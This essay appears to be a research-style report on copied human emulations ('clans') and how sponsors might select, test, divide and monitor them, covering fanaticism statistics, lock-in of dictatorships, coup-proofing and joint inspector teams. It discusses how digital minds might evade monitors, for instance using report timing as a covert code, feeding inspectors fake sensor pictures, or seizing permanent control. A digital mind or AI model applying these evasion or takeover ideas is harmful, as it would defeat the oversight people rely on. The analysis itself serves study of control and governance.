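Althaus and his co-authors distinguish fanaticism from strong moral conviction, and cite Martin Luther King as an example of the latter. He held radical views for his time, but he stayed open to evidence, sought allies across racial lines and opposed violence.

King would have done very well on most of the commitment tests described earlier, because he went to jail for his cause and kept working for it under threat of death. A recruiter who measured only how much a candidate would sacrifice could not tell him from a fanatic.

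The essay draws on the philosopher Paul Katsafanas, who connects fanaticism with sacred values, which people refuse to trade for anything else. But Martin Luther King Jr. presumably would not have traded away equal rights either, so that refusal alone cannot distinguish fanatics from people like him.

A footnote in the essay suggests that outsiders also need to know how much the template's sacred values demand of people who don't share them. Somebody who holds human rights sacred is fairly easy to satisfy, because people can live in a great many ways without killing or torturing one another, but very few ways of living would satisfy somebody who wants everyone to obey a long list of religious rules. A sponsor has little reason to ask about these demands as long as they fall on somebody else.

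### The record since 1800

Althaus and his co-authors listed 116 episodes of intentional mass killing since 1800 with more than 100,000 deaths each. The ten worst account for 181 million of the 266 million total deaths, or 68 percent. They judge that fanaticism was a major driver of eight of the ten, including the Taiping Rebellion in China and the killings under Hitler, Stalin and Mao. They attribute the other two, King Leopold's rule in the Congo and the First World War, mainly to greed and to rivalry between states, respectively.

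They also sorted the episodes with more than 500,000 deaths by who did the killing. Fanatical actors caused 174 million of the 253 million deaths (69 percent), and non-fanatical actors caused 40 million. Totalitarian regimes, most of them fanatical, killed 153 million people, while democracies were responsible for less than 3 percent of the total.

These results depend partly on the counting method. The list divides the Second World War into three entries and includes deaths from disease and hunger in three older episodes with poor records. Measuring deaths against the world's population at the time would probably have put the Napoleonic Wars in the top ten and lowered the fanatical share to seven of the ten. None of these choices changes the broad result, since the Taiping Rebellion, the Second World War and the regimes of Stalin and Mao together almost certainly killed more than 100 million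 people.

Critics argued that it is circular to count only intentional killings and then find that ideology caused them. The reply was that people also kill intentionally for land, wealth or strategic advantage, as Leopold's agents did, so the rule doesn't guarantee the result. That answers the charge, but the rule still affects the totals. It leaves out famines in British India that killed 25 to 30 million people and Mao's Great Leap Forward famine, which killed about 30 million. It includes the Ukrainian famine of the 1930s because there is evidence that Stalin deliberately made it worse. A more serious weakness is that the theory's proponents also decided which killings to attribute to fanaticism.

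Other critics said the argument neglects violence by liberal states. They mainly cited Indonesia, where anti-communist purges killed between 500,000 and a million people in 1965 and 1966 with American encouragement and intelligence support. Defenders of the essay replied that fanatical anti-communism drove the killings and that the United States violated its own principles by supporting them. The critics answered that communists make the same excuse for Stalin. The defenders responded that a liberal state has to evade its own courts, press and legislature to commit such crimes, whereas a Leninist party abolishes those checks on purpose.

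Despite that difference, the argument should worry a liberal sponsor. If people defending a free society can become fanatics, choosing a devoted defender of freedom as the template would not rule out a fanatical clan. The clan would also have no dissenting officials to leak documents to the press.

A reader commenting on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* objected that getting rid of fanaticism might prevent another Hitler but not another Genghis Khan, since the Mongols conquered much of Asia without thinking their enemies evil. The reader thought great atrocities happen when one side becomes far stronger than the others. The reply was that conquerors are less dangerous than fanatics in the long run, because they will bargain and don't want to make anyone suffer forever.

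A clan may endanger its neighbors through both its numbers and its zeal. Copying a loyal person a million times would make one side much stronger, even if the copies were docile and hated nobody. An ambitious sponsor could use them to conquer a continent. Zealous copies might also go on killing after the sponsor had everything he wanted.

### How many people want their enemies to suffer forever?

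To find out how common the most extreme wishes are, Althaus and his co-authors surveyed 3,082 adults in six countries. They kept the 1,084 who passed attention checks and met other conditions, such as saying they had answered honestly.

A respondent counted as "consistent and concerning" only if they endorsed a statement in favour of eternal punishment, chose "forever" when asked how long the worst people should feel unbearable pain, and said that at least 1 percent of humanity deserved it. The table shows the results for each of the three statements.

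| Statement the respondent endorsed | US, UK and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| If hell did not exist, we should create it for all evil people | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| The world should have a system that makes deserving people feel unbearable pain forever | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| I would create such a system if I could | 7–11% | 16–23% |

These numbers are weak evidence of what anyone would do. The respondents were members of online panels, and some probably clicked quickly to earn more per hour. Only 13 percent of the Pakistani respondents met the conditions. Of those who did, 51 percent wanted to create hell, but only 10.5 percent also gave the other two answers. Many people may have meant only that they strongly disapprove of evil. Support for creating hell correlated at 0.25 with a measure of sadism and at 0.26 to 0.37 with several questions about fanaticism.

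Even if the true share is only a few percent, a sponsor could easily choose such a person by accident, because ordinary loyalty tests don't include questions about hell. If one finalist in twenty holds this view, a police clan has a one in twenty chance of consisting entirely of people who hold it, and they would have no colleagues to hide their conduct from. An emulated prisoner could also suffer for as long as somebody kept the computer running.

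### Why copying would remove some of the usual limits

Human movements contain fewer fanatics than their size suggests, because some members conform under pressure and others join for their careers. Althaus and his co-authors guess that between 5 and 25 percent of the Chinese Communist Party's more than 100 million members are true believers. Many fanatics can also reform. But a zealot's copies would all be true believers, and a sponsor could prevent them from reforming by resetting them every evening.

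The essay gives several reasons why fanatical movements tend to lose in the end, and copying would weaken most of them:

- Talented people leave. Nazi Germany drove out many of its best scientists, who then helped its enemies. Copies can't emigrate unless someone steals them.
- Fanatics find it hard to form alliances, because they regard moderates as weak or corrupt. A clan can grow without persuading anybody, so it has less need of allies. Althaus and his co-authors speculate that fanatics would be especially keen to use mind uploading to outnumber everyone else.
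- Dogma produces bad decisions and slows science. This would remain true of a clan, and might be worse, since all its members would share the same blind spots. But fanatical regimes have managed to develop rockets and nuclear weapons by letting some experts think freely, and a sponsor could use a second template for research.

### A war that kills nine in ten

In Shulman's war example, a power that strikes first destroys its rival but loses 90 percent of its own inhabitants to retaliation. He spends only one paragraph on the example, so this report's checks on it are inferences and use invented numbers where he gives none.

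Suppose an inhabitant cares only about herself and has a one in ten chance of surviving a war. She would favour attacking only if victory made her life more than ten times as good. Copies who care only about their cause would count deaths only as lost computers and lost time. If their clan controls half the world, and victory would give it everything after a period of rebuilding, they would favour attacking whenever the chance of permanent defeat is below one half.

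The time the clan would lose depends on how fast the economy grows. Growing from 10 percent of its old population back to 100 percent takes about 3.3 doublings. Shulman cites Robin Hanson's work suggesting that an emulation economy might double every few weeks. At three weeks per doubling, the clan would recover in about ten weeks. At 3 percent growth a year, recovery would take about 78 years, during which some third power could overtake it. The example therefore works much better in the economy Shulman expects than in one like today's.

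It also assumes that the spoils of war would help pay for the new computers. A first strike that completely destroyed the other side might leave land and minerals but few working factories. The clan would have to rebuild with the tenth of its own industry that survived, or perhaps less if the retaliation had targeted chip factories.

Some of the difference between the two populations comes from backups. A self-concerned emulation could also start again on a new computer if her saved state survived. If she believed the restarted copy would be her, she would face a long interruption and the loss of recent memories instead of a 90 percent chance of death. She would then be harder to deter too, though she would worry about whether anyone would bother to restart her. A clan could not recover if no saved state survived. A rival should therefore threaten a clan's saved states and its cause, because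 threatening its members would achieve little.

The most important assumption is that everyone in the attacking country belongs to the clan. If ordinary people lived there too, the country would permanently lose most of them, and so would its enemy. An altruistic template would refuse to start such a war, but a zealot whose cause required victory might start it.

Even a clan that isn't afraid of losses would usually do better to settle than to fight, since war would destroy most of its computers. Althaus and his co-authors review five reasons why states go to war anyway and argue that fanaticism strengthens four of them. Fanatics overestimate their chances, treat disputed things as impossible to share and are hard to trust when they promise peace. They may also want war as much as their leaders do, which removes the restraint that reluctant soldiers and citizens can place on leaders.

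Distrust could cause a war the clan did not want. A neighbour who believed the clan would accept 90 percent losses could not rely on deterrence, and would have a reason to strike before the clan grew stronger. Zealots' threats are easy to believe, but their promise to leave the neighbour alone is less convincing if their doctrine is that the neighbour is evil.

### How loyal copies could make a dictatorship permanent

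Dictators need other people to carry out their orders. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, clerks can lose a list of names, and police officers can warn a friend who is about to be arrested. A few refusals may encourage others, and the dictator can't be sure how many there will be. That uncertainty is one reason to avoid giving the most extreme orders.

Shulman thinks copying could end a ruler's dependence on people who might refuse orders, and create "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". If the army, civil service and police were filled with regularly reset copies of one obedient person, hardly any of the copies would be likely to refuse, and there could be enough of them to watch each resident individually.

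The ruler could also test in advance which orders the police would obey. He could run a few thousand copies, order them to fire on a simulated crowd, and then delete them. If they refused, he could look for another template without any real officer learning of the order. An ordinary dictator who tests an order on his real police risks a mutiny.

Judging by history, the most extreme regimes are already hard to overthrow from within. Althaus and his co-authors note that Stalin and Mao kept power until they died, and that foreign armies ended the Nazi and Khmer Rouge regimes. Peaceful protest has brought down many governments, as in the Philippines in 1986 and Tunisia in 2011, but those governments weren't fanatical. The communist governments of Eastern Europe that fell in 1989 had lost some of their protection when Mikhail Gorbachev began to liberalise the Soviet Union.

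A ruler's death has been a more reliable limit, and emulation could remove that too. Althaus and Baumann ask what would have happened if Hitler or Stalin had been able to use advanced AI, upload his mind and rule indefinitely. This would be lock-in, a state of affairs that nobody inside it can change.

However, "permanent" may be too strong. As an invented example, suppose that each year a dictatorship has a 2 percent chance of collapsing after the ruler dies, a 2 percent chance of collapsing because soldiers or officials turn against it, and a 1 percent chance of losing a war. It would have an even chance of lasting about 14 years. The table shows what happens as the ruler removes these risks.

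| Risks that remain | Chance of ending each year | Even chance of lasting |
|---|---|---|
| Succession, defection and war | about 5% | 14 years |
| War, plus a 0.5% chance that the clan revolts | about 1.5% | 46 years |
| War only | 1% | 69 years |
| All risks together kept very low | 0.07% | 1,000 years |

In this example, a clan that obeyed perfectly would make the regime last about five times as long, but the regime would become nearly permanent only if the ruler also had no dangerous foreign enemies. He might remove that threat by conquering them or by acquiring weapons that would deter an invasion. The chance of revolt also matters, because the clan is the only group in the country strong enough to remove him.

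A zealous clan would preserve a doctrine rather than the ruler's power. If the ruler later wanted to free the prisoners, the copies guarding them might stop him, and after his death the clan might run the country to serve the doctrine. Docile copies would presumably count the votes if he decided to hold elections. Outsiders would have reason to fear the zealous clan more, even though it would be less useful to the dictator, because no single person's change of heart could end its rule.

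### The same police force under a liberal constitution

Shulman points out that an incorruptible, uniform police force could also do good. It could prevent people from building weapons of mass destruction, control dangerous experiments on emulations, or enforce a liberal democratic constitution.

The last of these is more plausible than it sounds. In an ordinary coup, the plotters need only some of the army to join them and the rest to stay in barracks. If every soldier were a copy of someone who would never obey an unconstitutional order, the plotters could not recruit any of them. A president who tried to cancel an election could not get any soldier to enforce the order.

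But voters also have to be able to change the constitution. If engineers in 1900 had scanned a scrupulously fair judge and permanently staffed the police with his copies, he would have sincerely believed in equality before the law but might also have believed that women should not vote. When voters later amended the constitution to let women vote, his copies would have had to enforce a rule that they found absurd and had learned of only that morning. Copies loyal to the amendment procedure would have enforced it, while copies loyal to the constitution as they remembered it would have refused, believing they were defending it.

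Even if the law were never amended, the clan's interpretation of it would cause trouble. Ordinary police officers and judges disagree about what counts as a threat to public order, and their disagreements allow the law to develop. Copies of one person would agree with one another even when they were all wrong.

Others would also be tempted to capture the clan. Althaus and his co-authors argue that turning a democracy into a totalitarian state is hard because a would-be ruler has to dismantle many separate checks. A constitutional clan would make most of those checks depend on one saved file. Whoever replaced that file, or altered it slightly, would control the army, civil service and police by the next morning. This danger comes from the clan's uniformity, so it would exist even if the original template were as good as King.

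### Why a test of loyalty may reject good people

If so much depends on the first templates, it makes sense to screen them for malevolence, as Althaus and Baumann propose. They note that malevolent traits seem relatively stable over a person's life, which suggests that copies would keep them. Their main evidence that malevolence in leaders contributes to great harm is that Hitler, Stalin, Mao and many other dictators seem to have had such traits. They admit that the link may be weaker than it appears, since historians may notice cruelty more readily in leaders who did great harm, and instability or extremist ideology may have mattered more than personality.

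A good test of malevolence, if someone developed one, would stop a sponsor from copying a sadist but could miss the most dangerous kind of zealot. Althaus and his co-authors stress that many fanatics commit atrocities out of sincere moral conviction and would die for their cause, while malevolent people are usually self-centred. A sponsor looking for low self-interest would already reject many self-centred candidates, but a selfless fanatic would do well on the sponsor's criteria and might pass the malevolence test too.

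A screen meant to protect everyone else would therefore have to look for fanaticism as well. Engineers could stage situations to test for each of its three features. They could give a copy good evidence against its cause and see whether it reconsidered. They could let it get to know a likeable member of the group it opposes, and later see how it treated that person. They could offer it a violent shortcut to something it badly wanted. King's record suggests that he would have passed all three tests and remained just as committed.

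The sponsor, however, will be running tests of its own, and the two sets of tests reward different answers:

| Staged situation | What a loyal copy does | What a good copy does |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger offers money for a secret file | Refuses | Refuses |
| A colleague steals from the pension fund | Reports it | Reports it |
| The sponsor orders the arrest of peaceful protesters | Arrests them | Refuses |
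| The sponsor orders the destruction of evidence of a killing | Destroys it | Keeps it |

The tests for loyalty and good character agree in the first two situations, so a sponsor can sincerely believe it is choosing a person of good character. In the last two, every candidate who passes one test fails the other. Suppose 1,000 finalists all resist bribes and report thieves, and 300 of them would also carry out both harmful orders. A sponsor who selects for loyalty in all four situations will choose from those 300, while one who selects for good character will choose from among the other 700.

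The conflict is smaller if the sponsor wants copies loyal to lawful procedure, since they would refuse illegal orders as well. It would return if the law permitted the arrests. A tax office might never give an order to which the two groups would respond differently, but a secret police force probably would.

Althaus and Baumann also warn that people could use character screening to select against rebelliousness and independence. If scientists found a reliable way to identify people who refuse to harm the innocent, a dictator could use the same test and choose from those who failed. Publishing the test would help an honest government and a dictator equally, unless somebody other than the sponsor had the power to reject a template.

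An outside body with that power could protect people from a firm or movement that wanted a clan. Such a body would be hardest to establish if the government were the sponsor, because the government would appoint the examiners and, once the clan was running, the police who enforced the examiners' decisions.

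## Could a sponsor get reliable copies without choosing zealots?

Clans that rebel over a peace treaty or kill for a doctrine do so out of devotion, and Hanson doubts that sponsors need devoted copies. In his reply to Shulman on Overcoming Bias, he argues that property rights, contracts and trade could cheaply deliver most of the gains Shulman expects from superorganisms. He points out that farmers who could not get enough food from their land have long faced starvation, and that more efficient farmers have often displaced them. This did not require farmers to be devoted to one another.

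Emulations would have an advantage over farmers, because they could agree to the terms of their lives before those lives began. In Hanson's version, an emulation agrees that it will start with certain resources and that its life will end when it can no longer pay to live. For example, a tax clerk might agree that each of his copies will get a week's computer time, keep whatever it earns, and stop running when it cannot pay the rent. Every copy would remember from the start that it had accepted the deal.

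Hanson expects some selection for people who accept such deals peacefully, but probably much less than a devoted superorganism would need. Suppose, for illustration, that a sponsor wants someone in the top 5 percent for competence but only in the top half for honesty and for emotional stability. If these traits are independent, 125,000 people in a country of ten million qualify, compared with 62 in the earlier calculation, which required the top 5 percent on all four traits.

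The sponsor still has to make cheating unprofitable. Suppose a copy could steal $1,000 with an even chance of getting away with it. If the sponsor holds back $1,500 of the copy's pay until auditors have checked its work, stealing would lose the copy $250 on average (half of $1,000 minus half of $1,500). If the copy will not live until the audit, the money has to go to someone it cares about, such as its widow or a longer-lived copy. Deposits like this work on people with ordinary self-interest, but they would have little effect on the selfless template that Shulman's methods call for.

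Shulman's selfless copies would at least not steal from one another. Hanson answers that emulations will need property rights anyway, because copies of other people might rob or enslave them, and that applying an existing legal system inside a clan costs little extra. He concedes that employers will probably train one worker intensively and copy that worker for many tasks, so the copies will agree on values more easily and cooperate a bit better. But he sees no particular reason for this to produce much more cooperation on larger scales.

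Hanson's argument is stronger for ordinary work. An employer can check a tax return or an engineering drawing, and a court can usually undo the damage if one copy cheats. But a sponsor who wants copies that run for an hour at their peak still needs a template who accepts deletion, even with a contract. The template signs before the copy exists, and the copy may feel differently with ten minutes left. Bostrom and Shulman's worry that consent may not protect an unusually compliant person's copies also applies to these contracts.

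### Where no court can enforce the contract

Shulman thinks superorganisms would have their advantage in areas where legal methods are unavailable, such as piracy and politics. Emulated labour would be a much larger share of business costs than any software is today, so the temptation to steal it would be greater than any software company has faced. A contract can forbid an engineer's copy to send a duplicate of itself to a competitor, but if the competitor is in a country that ignores the contract, nobody can punish either of them. Leaked secrets pose a similar problem, since a court can award damages but cannot make a rival forget what it has learned.

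A bodyguard's contract is even weaker. People who plot to kill a president usually plan to control the courts afterwards. If a bodyguard helps them succeed, nobody will confiscate his deposit, and the new government may reward him. In war, an enemy can offer a deserter both money and protection from the court that would have punished him.

Property rights also depend on police, who could break the rules themselves. Shulman notes that a government might struggle to enforce regulations on emulations without emulated police, and suggests that these police might be superorganisms, to keep their values stable. If he is right, Hanson's system of contracts would depend on a few copies whose loyalty does not come from a contract.

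Human governments manage with police officers and soldiers who are mostly not zealots, and, as Hanson points out in his reply, even people with identical values may coordinate badly. But human forces contain many different people, some of whom will refuse to join a plot. A sponsor that relies on copies has to get that protection another way, such as by choosing a template who would refuse or running several clans that watch one another.

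### A template who would refuse unlawful orders

For work that contracts cannot secure, a sponsor could choose someone loyal to rules and procedures, such as a scrupulous judge or auditor, instead of someone loyal to the sponsor. Copies of that person, like the constitutional police force described earlier, would refuse an illegal order.

A leader who wants to keep power by any means is better served by sponsor-loyal copies than by rule-bound ones, which are better for voters, his opponents and his successor. He would gain something from rule-bound copies too, because the next government could not use them to jail him without a lawful conviction.

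He could also make promises that people believed. Suppose a president offers rebels an amnesty. The rebels value a peaceful life at 100, arrest after surrendering at −400, and fighting on at −50 (all invented numbers). If the police will do whatever the president says, the rebels may think there is a 50 percent chance that he will break his word. Surrender is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 400 = −150, so they keep fighting. If the police would refuse to make an arrest that violated the amnesty, the rebels might put that chance at 5 percent. Surrender is then worth 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 400 = 75, so they surrender and the war ends.

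Foreign lenders and neighbouring states would reason the same way about debts and borders. A sponsor that needs their cooperation might therefore choose copies that will sometimes refuse its orders. A dictator with no strong neighbours or organised opponents would lose power by making that choice and gain little from other people's trust.

Loyalty to rules has its own weaknesses. Copies know only what reaches their computers, so a president who controls the computers could show them a forged court order. They would need a way to confirm that an order came from the court, such as digital signatures, which anyone can verify but only the judges can produce. The copies might also obey a cruel law, or do nothing in an emergency that the rules did not cover.

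### Several clans that check one another

Organisations that handle nuclear weapons commonly use a two-person rule, so that no one can cause a catastrophe alone. Bunn's *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004) reports that Russia's nuclear weapons guards use a three-man rule. Two copies of the same template would provide little of this protection because both would share any disloyalty in the template, so the second guard has to come from an unrelated clan.

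Suppose the sponsor uses three clans, each with an independent 1 percent chance of being disloyal, and divides the work so that a coup would need two of them. The chance that exactly two are disloyal is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99, and the chance that all three are is 0.01³. Together these come to about one in 3,400, compared with one in 100 for a single clan.

However, with three clans, the chance that at least one is disloyal rises from 1 percent to about 3 percent. One disloyal clan could not seize the government, but it could sell any secret it knew. Three clans therefore protect weapons and troops better than secrets, unless each clan knows only part of each secret. Adding human guards involves a similar trade-off. Bunn notes that a larger guard force is more likely to include a traitor but has enough people to ensure that nobody works alone. Working in pairs also doubles the number of copies a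 job needs. The extra cost hardly matters for guarding a few launch keys but would be hard to justify for processing tax returns.

Two disloyal clans would not necessarily work together. One might want money for its copies and the other a holy war. They would also have to find each other. *Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan 1999), a study of how Middle Eastern rulers prevent coups, argues that a plot that needs more military units requires more communication, which makes discovery more likely. If each message between plotters had a 1 percent chance of exposing them, 100 messages would expose them 63 percent of the time. Copies within a clan might need very few messages, because each can guess what the others will decide. Copies from unrelated clans would have to find out whether the others were willing to join.

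Making the risks independent is harder. If the sponsor chooses all three templates with the same tests, a rival who learns how to beat those tests can send a spy to each competition. The table shows what happens if part of each clan's 1 percent risk comes from a flaw or event that would affect all three clans at once.

| Share of each clan's risk that affects all three | Chance that at least two clans are disloyal |
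|---|---|
| None | 0.03% |
| One tenth | 0.12% |
| Half | 0.5% |
| All | 1% |

With only a tenth of the risk in common, the danger is already four times as high as with none.

Different tests would not help if one event could turn several clans against the sponsor. In June 1984 Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi ordered an operation against Sikh separatists who had occupied the Golden Temple in Amritsar. Officials suggested moving her Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter of her compound, but she refused because it would have damaged her reputation as a secular leader. On 31 October two of them killed her. One was a long-serving favourite and the other had recently joined, but both were Sikhs who had seen what happened at Amritsar. Bunn and Sagan, in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, use the case to warn against assuming that insiders will not conspire. In one database they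 cite, insiders conspired in about 10 percent of the crimes.

Loyal guards can fail together too. In 2004 thieves stole £26 million from the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland. The vault would open only if two managers cooperated, so the thieves took the families of two managers hostage. An enemy could threaten the templates' families. If it had stolen the saved states, it could also threaten to torture copies made from them.

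A sponsor that wanted independent risks would therefore pick templates with different backgrounds and causes, and have separate teams test them by different methods. It might even choose one loyal to the president, one to parliament and one to the courts. Their clans would be unlikely to join the same plot, but they might block one another whenever the three institutions disagreed.

### What rival armies prevent, and what they cost

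Many rulers have tried to protect themselves by dividing their soldiers into rival forces, which political scientists call counterbalancing. Quinlivan lists it among the "coup-proofing" methods used by Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria. The others were giving key posts to relatives or members of a trusted group, creating several security agencies to watch the army and one another, giving regular officers good technical training, and spending heavily.

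A second army has to be loyal and close enough to the capital to fight any troops who move against the ruler, but it doesn't need to be able to win a civil war. Iraq's rulers learned the danger of relying on one force in June 1973, when the regime's only security chief nearly overthrew them despite poor organisation and little political support. They then set up more security agencies.

In Syria, the second army became the threat. President Hafez al-Asad had put his brother Rifaat in charge of the Defense Companies, a force created to protect the regime. When Asad fell ill in 1983, Rifaat's four brigades were the largest force in Damascus, and the president came to suspect that his brother wanted to succeed him. He brought in the Special Forces and part of an armoured division to reinforce the Republican Guard, and Rifaat gave way after a stand-off of more than a month. If there had been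 only two forces in the capital, the president would have had to rely on the weaker one.

Syria had 15 successful coups between 1949 and 1970, the year Asad took power, and he was still president when Quinlivan wrote in 1999. But coups had also become less common in leading Arab countries, partly because officers had lost prestige through military defeats and military governments had failed to solve their countries' problems.

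Statistical studies suggest that counterbalancing the army with rival forces makes coups less likely to succeed but does less to prevent attempts. De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, combined data on many countries' security forces with 16 case studies. She concluded that rival forces work mainly by giving some soldiers a reason to resist, and less by making it harder for plotters to coordinate. De Bruin (2020), in *How to Prevent Coups d'État*, adds that the regular army's resentment of rival forces can provoke new attempts. According to *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, which covers the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, elaborate precautions kept rulers in office longer, but the general risk of a coup stayed high. Albrecht and Eibl (2018) find that the best precaution depends on whether the plotters are senior or lower-ranking officers.

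If clans behaved like human forces, a second clan would help most when it stood to lose from the first clan's coup. Copies that expected the plotters to delete them and run copies of someone else would have a strong reason to fight, while a clan that cared only about doing its job might serve the winner.

The sponsor would also have to create the rival clans early. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) starts from the problem that a dictator who splits up his forces risks military retaliation. A sponsor that had already filled its army and police with one clan would need that clan to tolerate the training of a competitor.

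This protection reduces a ruler's fighting power. Before the 1973 war with Israel, Egypt and Syria each received several hundred new T-62 tanks from the Soviet Union. Egypt gave them to the brigades that led its attack across the Suez Canal. Syria gave them to the Republican Guard and two armoured divisions that it held back, so its opening attack relied on older equipment and the new tanks joined later, under worse conditions. The Republican Guard seems to have lost much of its T-62 force in one attack on the third day. Iraq's divided command also left its regular army badly informed. Its chief of staff later said that Iraq's Republican Guard had invaded Kuwait in 1990 without his knowledge. Powell (2017) argues that dependence on such forces is most harmful when a ruler who fears a coup will not send them away from the capital.

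Copying would ease one of these problems, the shortage of trusted recruits. Rulers usually draw their most trusted units from a small group, which limits the units' size. Asad relied on the Alawites, a religious minority that made up about 12 percent of Syria's population. Quinlivan calculates that if every Alawite man aged 20 to 39 had joined the security forces, Syria would have had only 13.7 of them per 1,000 residents, while a state facing serious internal conflict may need 20. A sponsor could make as many trusted guards as its computers could run, and send some to the front without leaving the capital unguarded. But in 1973 Syria was short of modern tanks as well as trusted men, and a sponsor that kept its best weapons near the capital would still fight badly at the border.

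### Inspectors from both sides

Shulman's proposal for joint monitoring teams applies the same idea to rival states. Suppose two states, each governed through its own clan, want to ban a dangerous technology. A treaty would fail without inspections, and neither state wants the other's spies in its laboratories. Shulman suggests that joint teams, containing copies from both clans, could do the inspecting:

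- The team runs inside a program that protects the copies from tampering. Its code is open, so both states can check it.
- All members can examine the same feeds from the sensors.
- Each member has its own way to alert the outside world, so corrupting one side's copies would not silence the team.
- Messages are public, and too short to hide a code.
- The copies regularly forget what they have seen, through the resets described earlier.

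A state would then need to trust only its own copy to report a violation, and the limits on messages would restrict what the other state's copy could reveal. Bostrom and Shulman later describe a single digital mind that would inspect privately owned computers with full access, report whether it had found criminal activity, and then discard its memories of the inspection. They warn that cryptography might make some things easier to hide.

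Reports would have to go out at fixed times, because an inspector that could choose when to send its report could use the time as a code. Picking one minute of the day is enough to identify one building out of 1,440. A zealous copy might also raise a false alarm to start a war, so an alert should lead to a fuller inspection before anyone retaliates.

A more serious problem is that the host could deceive the inspectors by feeding them pictures of an innocent factory, just as a sponsor might stage a situation to test its own copies. The inspectors would want to install their own sensors and seal them against interference, but seals are not very reliable. Bunn and Sagan describe a study in which testers defeated all 120 common types of seal they tried, in about five minutes on average, using materials from a hardware shop and without being detected by the usual inspections. Bunn and Sagan recommend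 never relying on one protective measure.

Sending an inspector abroad also puts a copy of its mind on a computer in a rival's territory. A rival that broke into the program could search the copy for weaknesses, as with any stolen saved state, so a country would be wise to use different templates for its inspectors and its army.

Shulman thinks that scaling up these arrangements could eventually join many superorganisms into a singleton, a single order that governs the whole world. He sees this as a way to stop competition from pushing everyone to alter emulated minds in dangerous ways, though a singleton with bad values would itself be a catastrophe.

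Before outsiders trusted a template's copies with any of this, they would need to know who chose the person, what he had done when obedience and conscience conflicted, and which orders his copies had refused in tests. They would also need proof that the working copies came from the same unaltered state as the tested ones. A sponsor could publish a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes, but outsiders would still have to inspect the computers to make sure the sponsor was running that file. They would also want to see what the sponsor told the copies each morning, because a false briefing can make a loyal copy do harm without any change to its mind.

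The best evidence would come from letting outsiders run their own staged situations on the saved state, but that would also let them search for a bribe that worked. A compromise would be to run the tests in a sealed facility with both sides present and release only the results both had agreed to share. The outsiders would certainly stage an order from the sponsor to break the treaty. A template chosen to obey every order would fail that test, so a sponsor that wanted other states to accept its inspectors would need someone prepared to refuse such an order.
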